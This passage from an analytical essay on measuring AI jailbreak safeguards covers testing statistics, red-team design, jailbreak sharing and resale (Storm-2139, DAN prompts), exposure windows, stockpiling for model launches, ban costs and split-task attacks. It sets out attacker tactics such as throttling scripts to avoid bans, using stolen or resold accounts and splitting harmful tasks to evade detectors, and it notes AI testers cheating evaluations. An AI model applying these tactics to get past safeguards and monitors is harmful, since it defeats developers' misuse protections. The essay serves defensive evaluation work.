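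Participants spent about 16 hours on average in the original trial and about 11 in the public one. Both trials involved many people but mostly short searches, so they may provide little evidence about a jailbreak that one person could find only after 40 hours of learning how the classifiers react.

### How to read a clean result

A clean result still puts a limit on how often testers of this kind would find a jailbreak. If they find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

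λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For T = 3,000 hours, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the public spends 20,000 hours attacking the same safeguard, it could be expected to find up to 20. The number could also be zero, since a test that finds no jailbreaks gives no lower limit. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, so its limit is about three per 1,000 hours.

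A developer would need about 60,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak to bring the limit below one jailbreak in 20,000 hours of public attacks. At $40 an hour, that would cost $2.4 million.

The calculation also assumes that an hour of public searching is as productive as an hour of testing. If the public were only a tenth as productive, the limit would fall from 20 to two. If attackers had better AI tools than the testers, the limit would rise above 20. The safeguard and the definition of a universal jailbreak must also stay the same. The revised classifiers in Anthropic's public trial were a different system, so the clean result for the prototype didn't strictly apply to them.

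Attackers who learn also violate the assumption that the success rate stays constant throughout a search. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours of accumulated experience to find, 183 people who share 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, could easily miss it. If 100 dedicated attackers then spent 200 hours each, they might succeed far more than 20 times in those 20,000 hours, though many of the successes could be the same jailbreak.

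Testers may hope to reduce the danger by fixing whatever they find. *Murphy's Law, the Fitness of Evolving Species, and the Limits of Software Reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains why this works slowly for ordinary software. A large program has many flaws that each very rarely cause trouble. Testers remove the ones they find, but many remain, so the failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to total testing time, and halving the rate means doubling that time.

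Now suppose a safeguard has 1,000 possible universal jailbreaks, each of which takes an average of a million hours of searching to find. Searchers would then find one about every 1,000 hours. Testers with 3,000 hours would find about three, which the developer could fix. Attackers with 20,000 hours would then find about 20 of the remaining 997. An attacker needs only one, and it is unlikely to be one of the three the testers found.

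Fixing jailbreaks helps much more if there are few of them. With only three, each taking 1,000 hours to find on average, the testers would have an 86% chance of finding them all. A developer can get some idea of how many there are by checking how often separate teams find the same jailbreak. If the teams keep reporting the same ones, there may be few left, but if every report is new, there are probably many more.

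### Build a red team that resembles the attackers

A red team should have roughly the skill of the attackers the developer is worried about. UK AISI's experts took seven hours to develop a jailbreak, and it expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. An expert's time is therefore a cautious estimate of how long petty fraudsters would need, and may be about right for a state team. A developer concerned about both should recruit amateurs as well as professionals and report their results separately.

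Pay affects how long people keep trying. A $15,000 prize can justify at most 375 hours of work at $40 an hour, and only about 150 at the $98 an AISI expert might earn. The ransomware group in the earlier example could justify 2,500 hours. To imitate the group, the developer could offer a larger prize or pay testers by the hour, so that they keep working even when success seems unlikely. Hourly pay gives testers less reason to finish quickly, so a bonus for early success would help.

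The team's knowledge of the system also matters. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it may take the team fewer hours than an outsider would need.

Nasr and colleagues tested an automated attack on one defence against prompt injection. It succeeded 76% of the time without details of the defence and 95% of the time with them. The researchers recommend giving human testers full details. A developer could also run a second team that has only public information. If the informed team is much faster, the safeguard depends heavily on secrecy, and a leak could suddenly make it far weaker.

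Testers should have the same AI tools as attackers, including open-weight models that don't refuse to help. People should check any success an AI tool reports. In July 2026, UK AISI wrote that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of AI models' hacking abilities, and an AI tester might likewise learn to fool the judge instead of beating the safeguard. It helps to compare the jailbroken answer with an unrestricted one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, so testers could compare Fable's jailbroken answers with those Mythos gives without a jailbreak.

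The developer should also decide in advance when a search will end. People who give up are often those who have made the least progress, so letting everyone stop when they like can make the remaining testers look unusually successful. The developer could ask a random half of the team to continue for a fixed number of hours and let the other half stop whenever they want. The second group would give some evidence of how much failure people will tolerate, though paid testers may be more or less patient than real offenders.

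Records need to include the time spent on failed searches. Suppose ten testers each have up to 40 hours to find a jailbreak. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 30 hours, and the other seven use all 40 hours without success. The team spent 331 hours in total, or about 110 hours per success. Counting only the successful searches would give an average of 17 hours and make the safeguard look much weaker.

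The same records give points on the effort curve. Two of the ten testers succeeded within 20 hours, so an attacker of similar skill who spends 20 hours would have about a 20% chance of success. With so few testers, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A developer that wants to know whether the safeguard stops most fraudsters would need a larger team of testers. The records should also separate time spent learning about the system, writing prompts, waiting for software and checking answers, because AI tools will shorten some tasks much more than others.

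### What cheaper search does to thresholds in hours

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers can automate a search, the hours it would take people to do it by hand are a poor measure of the effort required.

A recent hacking test gives an idea of what sustained work by an AI agent costs. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no way in, so the models had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026). AISI had turned off the model's hacking safeguards, and breaking into a network isn't the same as finding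 a jailbreak, but both involve trying something, seeing why it failed and trying again.

That works out at less than $10 an hour. If an agent could search for jailbreaks as quickly as a person at that price, beating a safeguard that takes 100 hours would cost about $940 instead of $4,000. This is slightly more than the fraudster's $800, but it would fall to $470 if AI prices halved. Twenty agents that divided the work efficiently could also finish in five hours, so the attacker would no longer have to spend weeks on it.

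Developers can use the same tools to find jailbreaks before attackers do. Easier search may help developers more than attackers if a safeguard has only a few weaknesses, because developers can fix them all before release, but if it has thousands, attackers will still find some that developers missed.

A developer that requires 100 hours of expert effort should therefore specify what AI tools the experts had, and report their time and AI spending separately. It should repeat the test when better tools appear, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. Davies expects this to happen regularly, since his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time companies have improved their safeguards.

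## Account for sharing, sale, stockpiling and repair

Search time measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but most attackers don't have to find one themselves. Once somebody posts a working technique, everyone else need only obtain it and use it, so a safeguard that took an expert 100 hours to bypass may take the next person fifteen minutes.

### Why average search time misleads

Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find on average, with a 1% chance of success in each hour. A fraudster who gives up after two hours has about a 2% chance of finding it, so the safeguard would stop nearly all such fraudsters if none of them shared what they found. But 200 fraudsters who each try for two hours search for 400 hours in total, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. If anyone who succeeds posts the technique, the rest can use it too.

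Spread over everyone who uses the jailbreak, the cost is:

average cost per user = search cost ÷ number of users + cost of obtaining and using the jailbreak

At $40 an hour, the search costs $4,000. If copying takes fifteen minutes, or $10, the average cost per user falls from $4,010 for a single user to $50 for 100 users and $14 for 1,000. The $14 average combines about $4,000 for the person who finds the jailbreak with $10 for each of the other 999. A developer needs to estimate both costs, because the search cost affects how often new jailbreaks appear and the copying cost determines who can use them.

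### What a finder can do with a jailbreak

The cost to everyone else depends on what the finder does next.

| The finder's choice | What the finder gains | What other attackers pay | How the developer can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish it | Status | A few minutes of copying | By reading the same post |
| Sell it privately | The price, from each buyer | The price | By posing as a buyer, or from its logs |
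| Report it for a bounty | The reward | The cost of a new search | From the report |
| Use it in secret | Whatever the misuse brings in | The cost of a new search | Only from its logs |

Fast repair makes a jailbreak much harder to sell at a profit. If a jailbreak is worth $400 a month to a petty fraudster and works for five days, the fraudster should pay no more than $67 for it. A seller who spent $4,000 on the search would need 60 buyers at that price to break even. If the developer blocked the jailbreak after one day, it would be worth only $13 to each buyer, and the seller would need 300 of them. Every extra buyer also gives the developer another chance to detect the jailbreak.

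Buyers can also resell a jailbreak. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock*, a study of software flaws, that any number of people can hold the same secret at once. A seller can avoid resale of the technique by keeping it private and renting out access to a jailbroken model instead.

Bounties give a rough idea of the price. In the public trial of its classifiers, Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of searching, and most participants got nothing. The $15,000 reward that nobody collected in the earlier trial is far more than the $800 the fraudster could make by using a jailbreak, but far less than the ransomware group's $100,000. Herr and colleagues write that criminals will almost always pay more than the vendor for software flaws. Bounties therefore probably work best on people who couldn't otherwise make much money from what they find.

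An unclaimed bounty could mean that nobody has found a jailbreak, or that someone has found one and received a better offer for it. A developer could raise the reward in steps and see when reports begin to arrive.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The most detailed records of public sharing come from ChatGPT's first year. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or that others had gathered into datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 accounts. About 79% of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 continued sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

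The researchers grouped similar prompts into 131 "communities". More than 90% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts each. A few techniques lasted much longer than most because people kept copying and adapting what worked.

However, a prompt's popularity was a poor guide to how well it worked. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families succeeded on 68.5% of forbidden questions on average, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small families. Some of the questions, such as those about political lobbying, were mild enough that the model often answered them without any jailbreak. Of the 129 prompts sampled from the small families, 16 worked more than 95% of the time, and eight of those came from Discord. A developer that watches only the most popular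 posts would miss many of the best techniques.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family took much longer to spread from Discord, reaching websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They were sharing the jailbreaks without publishing them, so a developer counting public posts would underestimate their spread.

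These figures cover 2023, when safeguards were far weaker and a hobbyist could write a working jailbreak in an evening. People who find jailbreaks for today's best-defended models have put more effort into the search and may be less willing to give the result away. But FAR.AI's tests showed that public material still matters for weaker models.

### Storm-2139, a network that sold access

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, which the company calls Storm-2139, that divided the work among creators, providers and users. The creators wrote tools for bypassing the safeguards of AI services, including Microsoft's. The providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often with several tiers of service and payment. The users mostly made sexual images of celebrities. The group accessed the AI services with login details belonging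 to the services' customers, which it collected from public sources, and it gave its own customers detailed instructions.

Users of this service didn't need to know how to find a jailbreak or risk losing an account of their own. According to an anonymous tip to Microsoft's lawyers, one of the network's proxies, which passed requests on to the AI service, had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft doesn't confirm the number. If it was right and the creators spent 1,000 hours on their tools, they spent about 17 minutes per user. In that case, an evaluator who priced those hours at $40 each would be wrong to conclude from the $40,000 total that no amateur could afford the attack, because thousands of people shared the tools.

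The same structure made the network easier to disrupt. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website the operation depended on. Members began blaming each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company regards the members' reaction as a sign of deterrence. The reaction shows that they were frightened, but Microsoft gives no figures on how many users stopped or went to another seller.

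Illicit AI services that run on open-weight models would survive a seizure more easily, because a seller can put the same model on another server. A published jailbreak has no central website to seize, so the developer has to block the technique itself.

### Work out the exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the moment attackers can obtain a working jailbreak and the moment the developer blocks it. If people find jailbreaks at random times, the share of time during which at least one is available is:

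share of time open = 1 − e^(−finds per day × share made available × days to block)

Suppose people find two universal jailbreaks a month, share one in four of them, and the developer takes five days to block each shared one. Then the exponent is 2/30 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.083, and the model is open to people who copy jailbreaks about 8% of the time. If the developer blocks each shared jailbreak within a day, this share of time falls to 1.7%.

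The period of exposure starts when attackers get the jailbreak, which may be well before the developer hears of it. If three of the five days pass before anyone at the company notices, cutting the repair from two days to an hour only reduces the 8% to about 5%, and better monitoring would help more.

Unshared jailbreaks need a separate calculation. Suppose that of every four jailbreaks, the finders share one, report one and keep two for themselves. At two finds a month, that makes one new secret jailbreak a month. If each works for 60 days, an average of two are in use at any time, and the chance that at least one is working is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. So most of the time someone can jailbreak the model, even though copycats usually cannot. Repairing public jailbreaks faster further limits copycats but does not change the 86%.

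The harm an open day allows depends on the misuse. A fraudster who needs the model every day for two months gains little from a five-day window. Someone with a prepared list of 20 questions may need only an afternoon, and at these rates a new window opens about six times a year. For harms that need only a few answers, the developer should count windows as well as days.

### What happens after a repair

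Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success, large families | Best prompt, large families | Best prompt, small families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 68.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| June | 67.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November | 10.3% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

The June update hardly helped, and many of these jailbreaks therefore had an exposure window of months. The November version was much stronger. When the researchers attached one of the blocked prompts to a harmless arithmetic question, the model refused to answer, which suggests that OpenAI had added something that recognised the prompts themselves.

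Small automatic changes to the prompts' wording easily got around the repair. With these changes, the best prompt from the large families succeeded 85.7% of the time, up from 47.7%. The most successful kind of change raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, restoring about half of what the repair had removed. Beating the original success rate usually took fewer than ten rewrites, and four or fewer for the strongest prompts. An attacker who already had a jailbreak could therefore get a new one with a tiny fraction of the effort of the first search.

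Developers have since moved to classifiers they can retrain on variations of a jailbreak, and a good repair today may be far harder to evade. But AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had fixed in GPT-5.6.

Exposure lasts longer when blocked jailbreaks return in modified form. If half of all blocked jailbreaks return in a form that needs another repair, half of those return again, and so on, each discovered jailbreak leads to two periods of exposure on average. The share of time with a working jailbreak then rises from 8% to 15% with five-day repair, and from 1.7% to 3.3% with one-day repair. A developer can measure how often jailbreaks return by having its red team spend a fixed number of hours trying to revive each one it blocks. If the team can revive a jailbreak within minutes, the first repair was too narrow.

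A very broad repair can block harmless requests. The November safeguard blocked a sum because of the text around it, and a classifier that treats every unusual prompt as an attack will refuse many harmless requests from customers. One sensible approach is to block broadly on the first day and narrow the rule once the engineers understand the technique.

### What software flaws suggest about secret jailbreaks

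Nobody outside the groups that hold secret jailbreaks knows how long those jailbreaks last. Software security has better data on a similar problem. Governments and criminals stockpile zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them.

Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examines 207 exploits for secret software flaws from 2002 to 2016. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before the public learned of them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The exploits came from a private research group that Ablon treats as a stand-in for a government. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's secret flaws over a typical year, and 0.87% over 90 days. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections.

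Herr and colleagues found more overlap. They examined 2,679 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low because of poor records. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, within days of each other, but the project's list credits only one of them.

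The two studies measured different things. Bug hunters competing for rewards tend to look in the same places and find the easier flaws, and they have little reason to report a flaw after the vendor has fixed it. A government team may work on obscure flaws that few others would look for. Jailbreaks probably vary in the same way. A trick that any experienced tester would try might be rediscovered about as often as Android flaws, while one that took a state team three months to develop might stay secret for much longer.

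Both rates are low enough to limit what a bounty can achieve. If a developer pays for a jailbreak and blocks it, there may be only a one-in-eight chance that anyone else had already found it. The bounty then protects mainly against people who would have found that jailbreak later, and most of the jailbreaks already held in secret still work. A developer can estimate the rate for its own model by recording how many of the jailbreaks it receives are duplicates.

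### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Secret flaws can last for years, but attackers now exploit many flaws almost as soon as they become public. The average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch came out. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also gives −7 days. The security company Rapid7 reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0.

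These averages cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so they don't show that attackers exploit every flaw within a week. They still give developers reason not to assume that a public jailbreak will take 23 days to reach a wider audience, as it did in 2023.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, became a test in October 2026 of how much early knowledge helps attackers. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had noticed related bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team built working exploits with help from AI. The PHP Foundation then spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on October 21.

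*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two PHP flaws leaked a day before their planned announcement. The first attacks date from October 17, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), so someone knew about the flaws before the leak. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) attributes the October 17 date to Amazon. Widespread attempts to exploit the flaws began soon after the patches came out.

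By October 26 a Dutch research lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers set up to make the attack easy. The flaws were hard to exploit on ordinary servers, and the biggest hosts already had the fix.

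Skilled attackers did better. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers with AI-assisted exploits. Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reports that a new flaw reopened the same route in November, only about a month after the original patches. Software repairs can therefore have the same weakness as OpenAI's repair of GPT-3.5.

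### Where the comparison with software fails

Jailbreaks should have much shorter lives than software flaws, and an average of 6.9 years would be far too high for a closed model with active monitoring. An AI developer can protect every customer by changing its own servers once, whereas thousands of website owners each had to install the PHP patch. The developer can also search its logs for earlier uses of a jailbreak, while a browser maker can't see what happens on its users' computers. In addition, new models replace old ones every few months.

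Other differences favour attackers. A copied jailbreak may work exactly as posted, whereas knowing about the PHP flaws didn't give most people a working attack. Slightly rewording a blocked jailbreak can make it work again. A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. The most effective prompt that Shen and colleagues tested had been written for ChatGPT, but it also succeeded on 91% of questions to Google's PaLM 2.

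That last difference is a reason to copy the PHP Foundation's approach. A developer that blocks a jailbreak and immediately describes it in public may help attackers against a competitor that hasn't blocked it yet. The developer could instead tell other companies first and publish the details after they have had time to respond. For open-weight models, the exposure window never closes, because no company can repair copies that people have already downloaded.

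### When it pays to save a jailbreak

An attacker who finds a jailbreak in secret also has to decide when to use it. Using it may reveal it to the developer, and next year's model will be more useful for misuse. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this choice.

Let d be the number of months the attacker waits. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works is 2^(−d/h). Models double in capability every τ months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting, compared with a value of 1 for using it now, is:

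U = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/τ)

The first factor falls as the attacker waits and the second rises. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives 1/τ = (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/τ), which means that the extra value from another month exactly offsets the extra risk of losing the jailbreak. Solving for d gives the best delay:

d = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

The essay sets τ at roughly 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The table shows the results for three half-lives.

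| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |

Waiting benefits the attacker only if the half-life is longer than τ × ln 2, or about three months. With a six-month half-life, the attacker waits more than four months and accepts a 40% risk of ending up with nothing for an expected gain of 22%. A cautious attacker might well choose not to wait. The result also depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every 5.7 months, the best delay falls to three months and the gain to 8%.

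The essay concludes that developers may be overestimating their safeguards because they see only the attacks people are willing to reveal. It offers no direct evidence that attackers are stockpiling jailbreaks. It argues from the behaviour of well-funded groups that stockpile software flaws, and from the half-life, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks.

### Patience, rivals and the value of a better model

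The model assumes that money next year is worth as much as money today. Many criminals would value money today more, since they could be arrested or run out of cash in the meantime. If an attacker discounts future money by 5% a month, the best delay for a six-month half-life drops from 4.4 months to 1.7. At 11% a month, it drops to zero. A government with a steady budget can wait, so stockpiling is much more likely among state teams than among fraudsters.

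Rivals who find the same jailbreak shorten its half-life. Suppose the half-life would be six months if only the developer's improvements threatened the jailbreak. If other finders are as likely to expose it as those improvements are to block it, the combined half-life is three months and the attacker should use it at once. Fear of rivals can also reinforce itself, because an attacker who expects others to use the same technique soon has a reason to use it first, and the others have the same reason.

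The assumption about value is the weakest. In the model, each doubling of capability makes the jailbreak more valuable by the same amount. But the attacker benefits only from the gain over the outside option, and open-weight models improve too. If they stay one doubling behind, then by the model's measure a jailbreak adds one unit today (1 − 0), one unit after the next doubling (2 − 1), and one unit after the doubling after that (3 − 2). The attacker would gain nothing by waiting and would risk losing the jailbreak's entire value.

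The value of a jailbreak could also rise much faster than the model assumes. Some attackers want to do one thing that no current AI model can help with, such as shutting down a well-defended power grid. A jailbreak is worth nothing to them today, but perhaps an enormous amount once a capable AI model arrives. The essay also suggests that skilled people may not have started looking for jailbreaks because AI models are still too weak to be useful to them, in which case finding few jailbreaks in one AI model is poor evidence about the next.

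An attacker may also be able to use a jailbreak quietly now and again in 4.4 months. Using it now is worth 1, and if it has a chance q of surviving that use undetected, the later use is worth 1.22 × q. The total exceeds the 1.22 from saving it whenever q is above about 18%, so saving it unused makes sense only if the developer is very good at spotting a jailbreak the first time someone uses it. Better monitoring could therefore push attackers towards stockpiling, although it would also reduce what they can do with the stock.

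### Prepare for saved jailbreaks at launch

Stockpiled jailbreaks are most dangerous when a developer releases a much stronger model, because the attackers holding them are waiting for such a release. Techniques developed on the old model give these attackers a head start on the new one. The red team should have the same head start, so it could spend part of its time on the previous model, then test the new model with every technique it has found and with altered versions of those that are blocked.

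The developer can also make saving jailbreaks less attractive. A saved jailbreak is worth twice as much after one doubling, so waiting is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of still working by then. If the developer substantially changes its classifiers for every launch and this disables 70% of existing jailbreaks, the expected value of saving one is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of its value today, so the holder would do better to use it now. Some misuse would then happen earlier, but on a weaker model and where the developer can see it.

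A stockpiler can reduce the risk by holding several jailbreaks. If someone holds three unrelated jailbreaks, each with a 50% chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. If each has a 30% chance of surviving, the chance that all three fail is 34%. Ablon similarly advises people who use software flaws to keep a few for each program.

Launch records can give some evidence of whether attackers stockpile jailbreaks. Investigators could take each universal jailbreak they catch in the first week after a new model launches, test it on the old model, and search the old model's logs for it. If it works on the old model but nobody had used it there, the attacker may have saved it for the new one. Someone could also have found it quickly after the launch, particularly with an AI agent searching, so one case would be weak evidence. A burst of such cases after every major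 release would be hard to explain without stockpiling.

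## Add the cost of being detected and banned

In the examples so far, an attacker loses a few cents or a few minutes on each failed attempt. On a monitored service, the provider can also ban the attacker's account. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench don't simulate bans, so an evaluator who relies on them can underestimate how hard it is to beat a safeguard.

### The price of a failed attempt

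Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of an attempt, q the chance that an attempt leads to a ban, and k the cost of a new account. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, and each one costs c plus an average of q × k in lost accounts:

expected cost per success = (c + q × k) / p

Suppose p is 0.1%, c is $0.05, q is 2% and k is $50. On average, the attacker spends $50 on 1,000 attempts and loses 20 accounts, which cost another $1,000. The total is $1,050, or 21 times the cost without bans. If the success is a universal jailbreak, the fraudster with $800 to spend could afford the search without bans but not with them. The bans would cost the ransomware group only 1% of its $100,000.

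Bans matter most for automated searches. At these values, a script that makes 10,000 attempts would lose 200 accounts, worth $10,000 in total, while the attempts themselves cost only $500. Someone who works by hand spends ten minutes on each attempt, worth $6.67 at $40 an hour, so the $1 expected cost of bans adds only about 15%.

The pace of the search affects q, because thousands of similar requests in an hour are easy to notice. If slowing the script to one attempt every ten minutes cut q to 0.2%, a success would cost $150, but 1,000 attempts would take a week. The script can run unattended, so the main risk of going slowly is that the developer changes the safeguard in the meantime.

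The risk of a police report belongs in k as well. If one ban in 1,000 led to a police visit that the attacker would pay $20,000 to avoid, each ban would cost another $20 and each success another $400. This added cost applies only if the police can find the attacker. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) points out that investigators have far more trouble tracing activity to its source when criminals use stolen accounts.

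### What a new account costs

The $50 was an assumption, and many accounts are cheaper. Websites often verify new users by text message, and sellers with racks of SIM cards receive the code for a fee. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average fee in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK. Those averages cover social media, shops and other sites, but Castle's *How bots and fraudsters exploit free tiers in AI SaaS* reports that temporary phone numbers, some free, had received verification codes from Claude and OpenAI.

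Other attackers rent or steal an account. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes an advertisement for shared access to a ChatGPT Plus account at $6.99 a month. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* reports a $15 price for stolen login details. In Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, a seller offered a new account with an AI video service for $40, but the promised upgrade to a paid membership was a ruse.

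The table puts these prices into the formula and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Replacement account | Price | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| US text-message verification | $0.26 | $55 |
| Shared ChatGPT Plus account for a month | $6.99 | $190 |
| Stolen login | $15 | $350 |
| New account with a video service | $40 | $850 |
| Assumed price | $50 | $1,050 |

The fraudster could afford any of the first three. The $15 price is old, and average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, but even at $30 per account a success would cost only $650. The prices also leave out the attacker's time. If setting up each new account took half an hour, or $20 of the attacker's time, the $0.26 verification would cost $20.26 in total, and a success would cost $455.

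Some stolen logins are free. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a free sample of stolen data that criminals had released on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and included 561 login tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of which hadn't expired. But anyone else on the channel could use the same tokens, and some AI companies log users out when they detect this kind of theft.

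Resellers can remove almost all of the cost of bans. One service that Okta found keeps a pool of accounts, sends each customer's requests through them and charges 5–15% of the official price. At 15%, a $0.05 attempt costs $0.0075. If the seller absorbed the bans, a success would cost $7.50, which is less than it would cost on an official account that was never banned. A seller who kept losing accounts would probably raise the price or drop the customer. But according to Unit 42, many customers of such services are developers who want cheap access, and their ordinary requests make the attacker's harder to pick out.

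### Identity checks

A developer can try to make new accounts more expensive. The average text-message verification cost $4.93 in Japan, 19 times as much as in the United States. The Cambridge researchers attribute high prices there and in Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. But even at the Japanese price, a success would cost the fraudster only $149, so phone checks alone won't stop them.

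Stronger checks may do more. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie. Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which tie a login to a physical device, and hasn't seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey technology, and the criminals may have gone after easier targets. Neither measure helps much against someone who steals an account after its owner has passed the checks.

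### How to test the effect of bans

Clymer and colleagues propose a separate ban evaluation to find out how much time to add to a tester's score for each account the tester would have lost. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks, and experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use, which presumably include buying stolen accounts.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in 30 hours and would have lost four accounts along the way. If replacing an account takes five hours, according to the ban evaluation, the developer adds 20 hours and records 50. Testers learn of each ban when it would have happened, and they want a low score, so they have a reason to be as careful as a real attacker.

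Clymer and colleagues think one ban evaluation is enough for each set of identity checks. It may not be, because the price of stolen accounts can change while the checks stay the same. Converting money into time also hides differences between attackers. A $15 account represents about 23 minutes of work for someone who values their time at $40 an hour, but 15 hours for someone who earns a dollar an hour. Recording hours and dollars separately would be safer.

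The main test also estimates q, the number of would-be bans divided by the number of attempts. Published ban totals can't replace this estimate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million of the previous six months. But these totals include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and for other breaches of Anthropic's terms, and the company doesn't say how many attempts the banned users made.

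### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker who never looks suspicious doesn't get banned. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests what happens when an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Its benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, measures how much a strong, safeguarded model adds to what a weak, unrestricted one can do alone, and how easily a defender can detect the attempt.

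It has two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. The researchers kept a question only if safety-trained models refused to answer it, weak models usually got it wrong, and several strong models that didn't refuse gave the same answer. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, which left 50 in biology. The table shows how often attackers answered those 50 correctly.

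| Target model | Direct question | Best ordinary jailbreak | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the most difference on GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question. Some of the right answers will have been guesses, and building a working weapon takes far more than answering test questions correctly. The gains in cybersecurity were smaller, partly because the models refused fewer direct questions on that topic. *Magnet* (2026) found that splitting didn't meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 in the two scenarios it tested.

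Split tasks were also harder to detect. After training on examples, a detector that judged one prompt at a time scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.76 on split tasks. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Splitting a task therefore helps an attacker in the same way as slowing down, by reducing q.

### Monitors that remember

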